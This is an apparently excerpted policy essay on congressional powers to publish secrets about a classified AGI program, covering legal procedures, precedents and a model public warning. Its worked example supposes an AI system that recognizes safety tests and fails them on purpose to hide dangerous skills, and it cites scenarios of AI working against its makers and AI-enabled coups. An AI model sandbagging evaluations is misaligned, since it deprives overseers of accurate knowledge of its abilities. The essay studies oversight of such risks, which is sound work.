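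A similar dispute began in June 2021 over two scientists whom the Public Health Agency of Canada had dismissed from its high-security laboratory in Winnipeg. The House ordered the agency to hand over its unredacted papers. The agency sent them to the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians instead, but the opposition rejected this because that committee answers to the prime minister. The speaker reprimanded the agency's president in the chamber, and the government asked a court to keep the papers secret. An election then ended the House's order, and the government dropped its case.

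After the election, the parties eventually set up another group of members and former judges. The government published about 600 pages in February 2024, more than two and a half years after the original order. The members who had read them concluded that the agency's earlier redactions had mostly protected it from embarrassment. McGuinty had said the law did not allow redactions for that purpose in his own committee's reports. The abuse came to light only because people outside the government compared the two versions.

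The British House of Commons has a similar power but recently used it more cautiously. On February 4, 2026, it demanded all papers on Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, including any on his links to Jeffrey Epstein. It used a humble address, a formal request to the king that the government treats as binding. The address, reprinted in the Cabinet Office's *Part of a Return to an Address* (2026), exempts papers "prejudicial to UK national security or international relations" from publication and refers them to the Intelligence and Security Committee.

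The address did not specify what the committee should do with those papers, or whose view would prevail if it thought the government was hiding too much. Officials also make the first selection of papers to refer to the committee. In a letter of November 5, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, Little (2026), told the committee's chair that her staff would review a further set of documents to see which might need to be redacted and therefore referred. The government had published two sets by June, and a third went to the printers on November 26. It was still holding back other papers at the request of the police, a reason for delay that the address did not mention.

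### How often does a parliament win?

The British and Canadian intelligence committees have never overridden a prime minister's cuts to their reports, because the law gives them no way to do it. The German panel has published critical assessments, but these were not overrides, because the panel never needed the government's consent to publish them. When a Bundestag committee of inquiry sought the list of search terms that the American NSA had given German intelligence, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the government could withhold it.

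The two Canadian document disputes come closest to a successful override. In both, the House established that it could demand secrets against the government's will, and the public eventually read papers that ministers had tried to withhold. But the House never published a secret document while the government still objected. It used its power to force a negotiation, and former judges made the difficult decisions about what to release.

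Both disputes also began while the governing party lacked a majority in the House. A prime minister normally leads the largest party and can defeat a demand for documents before the government has to decide whether to obey it. American presidents often face a chamber controlled by the other party, so Congress should have more opportunities to overrule the executive than most parliaments do. But the full Senate is not known to have done so under Section 8.

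## Could these powers reach a classified AGI program?

Congress could use its disclosure powers on a secret AGI program, but the difficulty would depend on which agency ran the program and who told Congress about it. The powers in Section 8 and clause 11(g) belong to the two intelligence committees, which might never hear of a program inside the Defense or Energy Department. There is no public evidence that a secret AGI program exists in the United States.

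### What the government already keeps secret about AI

Private companies build the most advanced American AI systems, but in 2026 the government began to test them partly in secret. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on June 2, directs officials to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

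Trump's order describes this arrangement as voluntary and rules out using it to create a licensing requirement, but events that month made it look less voluntary. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, reports that the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new AI model, Claude Fable 5, the week after Trump signed the order. By June 26, OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system.

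Officials finished the detailed framework by August 1 but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1 to obtain it. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials were choosing which companies could release products without congressional oversight.

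The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, the government listed 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One of them was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Officials cited three exemptions for it, including the one for classified information.

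The public has also lost a source of information about the models. In June the administration reportedly told a Commerce Department testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

This secrecy concerns the testing of commercial products, but it still gives Congress a small, practical opportunity to use its disclosure powers. The Freedom of Information Act does not authorize agencies to withhold records from Congress, and the NSA's role gives the intelligence committees a reason to ask for the framework. Either committee could then vote on publishing the seven pages, though neither is known to have done so.

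### Proposals for a national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government start a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to develop AGI before anyone else. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The mission is public, and AGI is not its stated goal.

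In June 2026 Trump also seemed open to the government owning part of the leading AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed the idea, arguing that every major technological revolution produces calls for political control. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

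A national project modeled on the Manhattan Project would probably make a company's work secret, though partial government ownership alone would not. Under such a project, Congress would depend on the reporting rules of whichever agency ran it.

### Who would hear about it

| Who runs the program | Who in Congress should learn of it | Procedure for publishing over an objection |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency | The two intelligence committees, or only a few leaders if the president treats it as a very sensitive covert action | Section 8 or clause 11(g) |
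| The military | The armed services and appropriations committees | None specific to those committees |
| The military, with a waiver | Mainly the leaders of those committees | None specific to those committees |
| The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency | The same defense committees, unless its head waives advance notice | None specific to those committees |
| A company working on its own | Nobody, unless another law requires it | Usually unnecessary, because the work is not classified |

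Intelligence agencies call their most tightly restricted programs controlled access programs. *Congressional Oversight of Controlled Access Programs*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires an agency to notify the relevant committees and congressional leaders before it creates one, and requires the Director of National Intelligence to brief them at least every six months. So an intelligence committee would probably know that an AGI program existed, but it might not learn of a failed safety test for months.

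The military's equivalent is the special access program. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires the Defense Department to notify the defense committees and wait 30 days before starting one. The law also required annual reports, but that requirement ended in 2021, according to a note in the code.

The defense secretary can leave information out of the reports if including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight people who may be told about such a "waived" program. The law's definition of the defense committees also includes the two defense appropriations subcommittees, so the number could be as high as 12. The law doesn't require the information to be in writing, so a spoken briefing might be enough, and the members might have no document to show anyone.

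Read literally, this waiver covers only the contents of reports, so the duty to notify the full committees before a program starts remains. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, has a broader power under the U.S. Code (2020) and can waive the advance notice and the waiting period as well.

Members of the defense committees would also have more trouble publishing what they learned. Neither Section 8 nor clause 11(g) applies to their committees. If the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to publish a secret, senators would argue again, as Church and Griffin did in 1975, about whether a committee needs the Senate's permission.

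Section 8 may offer a way around this, because it covers "any information in the possession of" the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to the text Just Security reprints, and does not require the information to concern intelligence. If that committee obtained a report on a military AGI program, it could hold a Section 8 vote on it. Obtaining the report would be the hard part. Air Force rules from 2012, which FAS quotes, gave members of the intelligence committees automatic access only to special access programs that concerned intelligence. Members of both an intelligence committee and a defense committee might know the report existed, but would risk punishment for sharing it.

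### Could AI research be Restricted Data?

Most AI research could not be Restricted Data, even if the Energy Department did it, because that category is limited to nuclear subjects. It would not include a new method for training AI systems or the fact that a system deceived its testers.

If the system has learned about weapons, however, its answers to questions about bomb design could be Restricted Data, as could test results that revealed which designs work. The department might also argue that the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, contain Restricted Data if developers trained it on secret weapons files. That argument is plausible but untested, and it would matter mainly if someone wanted to publish the model itself, because a legislator could describe the model's deception without including any weapons information.

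Just Security points out that no criminal law generally forbids everyone from publishing classified information. Restricted Data has broader protection. Someone who passes it on intending to harm the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison, and someone who only has reason to believe it will have either effect faces up to ten years. A member who revealed it in a floor speech would still be immune, but an outside publisher would not. A Section 8 vote could not change these penalties, because one chamber cannot amend a statute.

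Some policymakers have suggested a similar system for AI research. Congress would have to pass a new law to create it, and private researchers could challenge that law under the First Amendment if it stopped them from publishing their work.

### When the information comes from a company

Section 8 and clause 11(g) require notice to the president only for classified information that the executive branch "submitted". A committee might therefore be able to publish what it learned from an AI company or its employees without giving the president a chance to object.

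The wording supports this reading. Point of Order (2014) reports that in 1976 Ribicoff described the committee's power to publish in the public interest as "the basic rule". Notice to the president is an extra step that the drafters required only for a particular kind of information, not for all classified information.

How much this helps depends on what the company knows and how it knows it.

- **The company's own research.** If a developer finds that its commercial model hides abilities during tests, that finding is not classified unless the government owns or controls the information or had it produced. The committee would not need a Section 8 vote. Under its rules, the chair and vice chair can approve the release of unclassified but sensitive material.
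- **A government test of the company's model.** Under Trump's order, officials can share classified assessments with developers. If a company passed one to the committee, the executive branch could argue that it had written the assessment and only lent it to the company. The committee could reply that an author and a submitter are different, but many senators might not accept the distinction.
- **Work under a classified contract.** This is the hardest case. The Department of Defense's 2010 rules forbade contractors and their employees to give Congress special access material without the department's approval. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) has since replaced them. Aftergood (2011), in *Air Force SAP Policy Limits Congressional Contacts*, reported a similar Air Force ban. If officials approve a contractor's briefing, they have arguably submitted the information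 themselves. If they do not approve it, the committee has a better case for skipping the notice, but the engineer who spoke may lose a clearance or face prosecution.

The committee will usually have received some of the same facts from an agency, so it would have to show that what it published came only from the company. Opponents could also argue that the Senate wanted the president to be heard before a committee published any serious secret, whatever its source. The full Senate or its parliamentarian would probably settle these questions, since judges tend to avoid such disputes.

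If the committee skipped the notice, it might also miss a warning from officials that a harmless-looking detail would expose a source or help someone steal the model. The committee could ask officials for a list of dangerous details while maintaining that the president had no right to stop the release.

### A worked example

Suppose an intelligence agency is training a powerful AI system in a controlled access program, with a company as contractor. The system does badly on tests of dangerous skills. An engineer later finds evidence that it recognized the tests and failed them on purpose. The agency's managers see this as a fault to fix in the next version and begin a 90-day training run with much more computing power. The engineer tells the Senate Intelligence Committee.

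The committee route could have failed at the first step if the engineer had not come forward. The committee would then have depended on the agency to decide that the deception was significant enough to report, and managers who thought it was an ordinary fault might honestly have decided that it was not.

The committee must then determine whether the engineer is right. The agency may say that the test was badly designed or that the system was confused. Senators would need experts to examine the records, but the agency controls access to the program. This stage could easily last longer than the formal procedure, and Section 8 sets no deadline until a member requests a vote.

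A majority must then favor publication. Some senators may believe the engineer and still vote no, because publication could reveal to China that the program exists and how far it has advanced. China might then speed up its own work or try to steal the system. Senators might reasonably prefer to press the agency in private, at least until it refused to stop.

If the committee votes yes, the party leaders can delay the notice to the president. The president can object, and the committee or the leaders can then fail to refer the objection to the full Senate. If they do refer it, most senators will first hear about the program in a closed session and have only a few days to understand a technical dispute.

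The requirement that the president object personally could help even if the committee never publishes anything, because the president would probably have to learn what the system did. An agency may not have told the president about the failed tests, or may have played them down. A president who reads the committee's account might decide to stop the training run.

Publishing information about a classified AGI program would not automatically stop it. The agency could continue the program while refusing to confirm the committee's findings. Congress could cut off its funding, but that would normally take a law, which the president could veto.

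Suppose the committee spends 30 days checking the engineer's account. In the fast case from the earlier calendar, the Senate could overrule the president and the committee could publish on about day 38, with more than half of the training run left. In the slow case, the committee would publish on about day 103, after the new system was finished. Disclosure could then still affect how the agency used the system, but not whether the agency built it. The slow procedure alone takes 73 days, more than twice the 30 days of early access in Trump's order.

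**One member alone.** A senator on the committee could reveal the deception on the floor the same afternoon without risking prosecution.

A quick disclosure would leave less time for checking. The senator might have misunderstood the engineer, and officials could deny the story without publishing their own records. Outsiders cannot judge a claim such as "the system deceived its testers" without knowing what the test was and what the system did. The senator may have only notes or memories of a briefing. If the senator does have technical records, reading them aloud could reveal details that help a foreign laboratory.

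If few people knew about the program, investigators would have a short list of possible sources for a senator's disclosure. An engineer who was the source would not share the senator's immunity. After the disclosure, the agency might tell the committee less about the next version of the system, when its members most needed to know.

The senator could request a committee vote first, which would give colleagues a chance to act and to correct mistakes. But if the committee voted no, the senator would defy a formal decision by giving the speech later, and the ethics committee would have a clearer duty to investigate than if there had been no vote. A senator who expected to lose would therefore have a reason to skip the vote, which is what the Senate wanted to prevent in 1976.

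The committee route is fast enough for the 90-day training run only if the leaders cooperate. A single member could always disclose the information in time, but the public would have much less reason to believe it.

### What writers on AGI have proposed

*AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a similar case. A fictional company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its newest system is working against its makers. A whistleblower gives an internal memo to *The New York Times*, the public is furious, and Congress issues subpoenas, but it has learned of the evidence too late to make the disclosure itself. The government then adds its own officials to a committee that oversees the company, and this committee, rather than Congress, decides whether to keep going.

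The story resembles what happened with Snowden, when the public also learned more from a leak than from Congress, but it isn't evidence that events would happen this way. In the story, AI research also speeds up so much that the systems do roughly a year's thinking in a week. At that rate, they would do about ten years' thinking during the slow Section 8 case.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people, possibly including a head of state, could use advanced AI to seize power because they would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. They recommend that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and avoid a single centralized AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

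Section 8 would work poorly against a coup led by the president. The committee would have to tell the president what it planned to publish and then wait up to five days, which would warn the plotters and give them time to act. The argument about "submitted" information would matter most here, because a committee that learned of the plot from a company's employee might be able to publish without that notice. A member who spoke immediately would also have a much stronger justification than in an ordinary dispute over secrecy.

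*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, a late 2026 proposal from the Center for American Progress, calls for a new committee of both chambers to address the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. Such a committee could bring together members who now see only the military or the intelligence side of a program. But it would not inherit Section 8 or clause 11(g), so Congress would have to write a disclosure procedure into the committee's founding rules to let it publish secrets over a president's objection.

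## What should a public warning about a secret AGI program say?

A warning should probably reveal that the program exists, why legislators think it is dangerous, who controls it and what decision is coming. It should leave out how the developers built the system. Deciding how much to reveal is hard because a harmless-looking fact can help people infer a dangerous one, and people who hear too little will guess the rest.

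### What each fact gives away

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom thought people easily overlook these hazards because they are often subtler than physical threats.

*Types of information hazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Bostrom's categories. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a powerful idea that people already know.

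Companies are openly trying to build AGI, so the idea is not secret. News of a classified program would mostly be an attention hazard, because rivals would learn that the US government takes AGI seriously enough to hide its work. The system's design and weights are data hazards.

| What the warning reveals | What the public gains | What a rival or criminal gains |
|---|---|---|
| The program exists | Voters and most members of Congress can start asking about it | A reason to speed up similar work, and a target for spies |
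| What the system can do | A sense of the stakes, and time to prepare defenses | Proof that the ability is achievable, and perhaps a clue to the method |
| Evidence that it is unsafe | A chance for outside researchers to check the claim | Possibly a way to exploit the fault |
| Who controls it | Knowledge of who is responsible and who could stop it | People to recruit, bribe or threaten |
| How the developers built it | Little, except for specialists | A shortcut that could save months or years |
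| The model's weights | Independent tests of the system itself | The system itself |

Publishing the weights would be reckless, because nobody could recall the copies. Most readers would learn little from the design, and it could help a rival a great deal. Voters need to know which agency runs the program and who can order a halt, and that information would be of little help to a rival. A warning can name those offices without naming any engineers.

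Evidence of danger is the hardest part of the warning to write, because a bare claim that the system deceived its testers will persuade few people, while the full test records might show a foreign laboratory how to improve its own system. A summary could state what the test measured, why the staff suspected deception, how often the suspicious behavior occurred and what else might explain it.

### Why warn anyone?

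If a program could endanger people far outside the government, those people have a strong claim to a say in whether it continues. They cannot exercise that claim if they don't know the program exists, and most of their representatives may not know about it either.

A warning could also correct mistakes. In the earlier example, an engineer reports that a system failed its safety tests on purpose, and the managers treat the failure as an ordinary fault. They might be right, but everyone who has checked works on the program. Outside researchers could suggest a better test or explain why the engineer is wrong.

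Publicity also puts pressure on officials who would rather hide a risk. That pressure matters most if the program serves one faction, such as a president's allies who plan to use it against their opponents. In that case, legislators would achieve nothing by raising the matter privately with the people they need to stop.

Some of the dangers of a public warning are familiar from earlier disputes. One party may publish only the evidence that hurts the other, and an agency may tell the committee less about its next system. A warning about a powerful technology could also start a race, provoke an attack or cause panic.

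### The senator and the superbomb

In 1949 a senator revealed a secret weapons program on television, apparently by accident. Wellerstein reconstructs the episode in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (2021), using a transcript that a monitoring company made for the Atomic Energy Commission.

That September the United States detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic bomb. President Truman at first wanted to keep the discovery secret to avoid panic. His advisers argued that the Soviets would probably announce it anyway, so he announced an "atomic explosion" in a short statement, without saying whether it was a bomb. Officials then secretly debated whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. In late October a committee of scientific advisers that included J. Robert Oppenheimer condemned a crash program on technical, policy and moral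 grounds.

On November 1, Edwin Johnson defended secrecy on a debate show, staged as a trial, about whether the atomic program was too secret. Johnson, a Colorado Democrat, sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the program for Congress. To show what scientists might give away, he told viewers that the scientists had been trying to make "a superbomb" and wanted one with a thousand times the effect of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and in the same answer he called this top secret.

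The remark attracted little attention until *The Washington Post* put it on the front page on November 18. Johnson told the paper that he had relied on "public sources" and "simple logic", a claim Wellerstein considers plainly false.

His figure was also a clue to how the new bomb would work. Time magazine reported that amateur physicists in Washington had noticed. The magazine cited estimates that the Hiroshima bomb had released up to a tenth of the energy in its nuclear explosive. At that rate, a perfectly efficient version would be only ten times as powerful, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful probably had to work differently. Rumors of a hydrogen bomb spread through the capital.

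Truman was furious and demanded that the Joint Committee stop its leaks. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later urged him not to build the weapon. According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman replied that they could have re-examined the question quietly if not for Johnson's "unfortunate remark". There had since been so much excitement that Truman felt he had to go ahead. On January 31, 1950, he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. He also secretly ordered officials to publish nothing more about it without his approval.

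Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced Truman's hand, but Truman was under other pressure too. On November 23 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. In a long secret letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*, Brien McMahon told Truman that few presidents had faced a graver decision. The National Security Council also recommended going ahead.

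Four days before the announcement, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed in writing to spying for the Soviet Union. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open how much this affected the January decision, but says the case influenced a second order, six weeks later, for an all-out program. Truman may also have found it convenient to blame Johnson when rejecting Lilienthal's advice. Johnson's remark probably made it harder for Truman to refuse the work, but he might well have approved it anyway.

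A legislator who reveals a powerful AI program could end up building support for it. Johnson told viewers how destructive the bomb might be, but not that the government's own advisers had just condemned a crash program. A warning that leads with a system's capabilities may sound like a reason to hurry, so the evidence of danger should come first.

### Would a rival attack?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts a more violent response than a race. They argue a state would sabotage a rival's project before the rival could gain a decisive lead in AI. The state might begin with covert operations and cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike the data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the expectation of sabotage would deter every government from trying to dominate the others.

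If they are right, a warning could provoke an attack by confirming a program that a rival had only suspected. The warning could also make an attack less likely if it led Congress to halt the program or open it to inspection.

But a rival would need to know how close the program was to success and where its computers were, and a warning doesn't have to reveal either. Sabotage might only delay the work, and it could start a war. The rival's spies may also already know about the program, as Fuchs's Soviet contacts knew about Los Alamos, in which case a warning would mainly inform the public. A vague warning could still be dangerous if it led the rival to overestimate the program, so legislators should state the system's known limits as well as its dangers.

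### The encryption warnings of December 2026

In 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Naming the affected methods would have helped attackers, but keeping silent would have given organizations less reason to replace them.

The NSA and two other government agencies made the first announcement on December 2. They disclosed that companies had reported the discoveries, which they said "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Yet the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Eight companies, including Apple and Google, supported the move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Neither the agencies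 nor the companies identified the weak methods.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, then added to the alarm in posts reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). He wrote that his company had been briefed on "a big deal" but that he could not give all the details. He advised people to assume that it affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods that secure websites today.

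Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell by more than 10 percent on December 3, to under $51,000 (Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*). Cryptocurrencies as a whole lost about $200 billion in 24 hours that week (Sabin, 2026, *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*). Bitcoin had been falling since September, so the warning cannot explain the whole slump.

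Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the public more practical help. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms. He said people generally "should not worry about their bank account security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and he said devices that update automatically would receive the stronger encryption.

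Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on December 5, after the market had fallen. The companies explained that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies were moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and did not name the algorithms.

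Most of this would have been just as safe to publish on December 2. Derek Johnson's CyberScoop article *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) described how the lack of detail had fed fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Sabin worries that fewer people will believe the next alarm, even if it is as serious as it sounds.

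Withholding the names did not stop people from working out likely answers. Soghoian (2026) recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods the NSA had flagged and inferred that the secret might be an attack on a common kind of elliptic curve. Advice can therefore reveal part of what a warning withholds. If legislators urged power companies to disconnect certain controls, readers would guess what the AI system could attack.

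Telling the government may also have hurt the companies. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of December 6 that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including a "first look" at findings. Other developers may hesitate to report a danger if they expect to lose control of their research.

A warning about a secret AGI program would need more evidence than the joint statement contained. Organizations could replace their encryption without understanding the flaw, but members of the public can't stop a dangerous government program on their own. Someone would have to persuade Congress or the president to act, possibly while officials deny that there is a problem.

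### Two sets of invented numbers

These numbers are invented and show only how the estimates combine. Imagine 1,000 cases like the engineer's, in which legislators can either publish a limited warning or press the agency in private. If they only press in private, 100 of the cases end in disaster.

| In 1,000 imagined cases | Hopeful estimates | Gloomy estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters without a public warning | 100 | 100 |
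| Disasters the warning prevents | 30 | 10 |
| Extra disasters because a rival hurries or attacks | 10 | 20 |
| Panic, lost access and other harm, counted as disasters | 5 | 5 |
| Overall effect of the warning | **15 fewer** | **15 more** |

Both columns assume the same danger, so two senators could agree about how dangerous the program is and still disagree about publishing. The result depends most on how many disasters a warning is estimated to prevent. If that estimate alone drops from 30 to 10, the hopeful case changes from 15 fewer disasters to 5 more. If only the rival's reaction doubles, from 10 added disasters to 20, the hopeful case still has 5 fewer disasters overall. The warning would cause more disasters than it prevents if the rival's reaction added more than 25.

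Timing and content both change these estimates. A warning issued after the training run ends will prevent fewer disasters. Adding the system's design might convince a few more experts and prevent 32 disasters instead of 30. But if it also raised the rival's figure from 10 to 35, the warning would do more harm than good.

The table leaves out consent. Someone who thinks people have a right to know about a threat to their lives might publish even if the expected result were slightly worse.

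### Making a short warning believable

A warning would be harder to dismiss as an attack on the president if members of both parties signed it. In 2018, Republicans and Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee agreed on several facts about the surveillance of Carter Page but published them in rival memos. A joint statement could list the agreed facts first and then give each side's disagreement in a sentence. But either party could block the statement or weaken it until it contained very little information.

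Outside experts could check the evidence if the executive gave them clearances and access. Legislators should settle beforehand what the experts may say in public, because a briefed expert who has to stay silent cannot reassure or alarm anyone. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who knew about the December findings were in this position. The experts might have permission to say whether the records are genuine, whether the records support the warning, and how confident they are. If an agency refused to clear the experts, legislators could at least report the refusal.

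Legislators could also release the information in stages. They would first disclose the program's existence and the reason for concern, then add test results once the agency had fixed the fault or secured the system. Speculation began within hours in the December episode, which suggests that the first stage must explain what is known to be safe and what people should do. Publishing a date for the next stage would make it harder for officials to drop the matter.

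A public vote on a secret report would show voters how their senators judged evidence that voters could not read. Section 8 already provides for an open vote on whether to publish, but senators could instead vote on a public sentence, such as "The classified report justifies stopping this program." The Senate could record which senators had read the report before voting. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the report, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed the text. Party loyalty could still decide the result, and voters would have to trust senators' judgment until the report came out.

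For the engineer's case, a warning that combined these methods might read as follows.

> A US intelligence agency is secretly training a powerful AI system. We believe the current version recognized safety tests and failed them on purpose, which hid dangerous skills. Two of the three outside experts who examined the records agree. The third thinks the tests were faulty, as does the agency. We have no evidence that the system has harmed anyone. The agency plans to finish a much more capable version within two months. We ask the president to stop the training until independent testers have examined the system. We are withholding its design and the test records, and will publish a fuller account in 30 days.

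The two-month deadline is the riskiest detail in this text, because a saboteur would learn from it how much time is left. But without it, readers could not tell whether Congress had to act that week or could wait for the fuller account.
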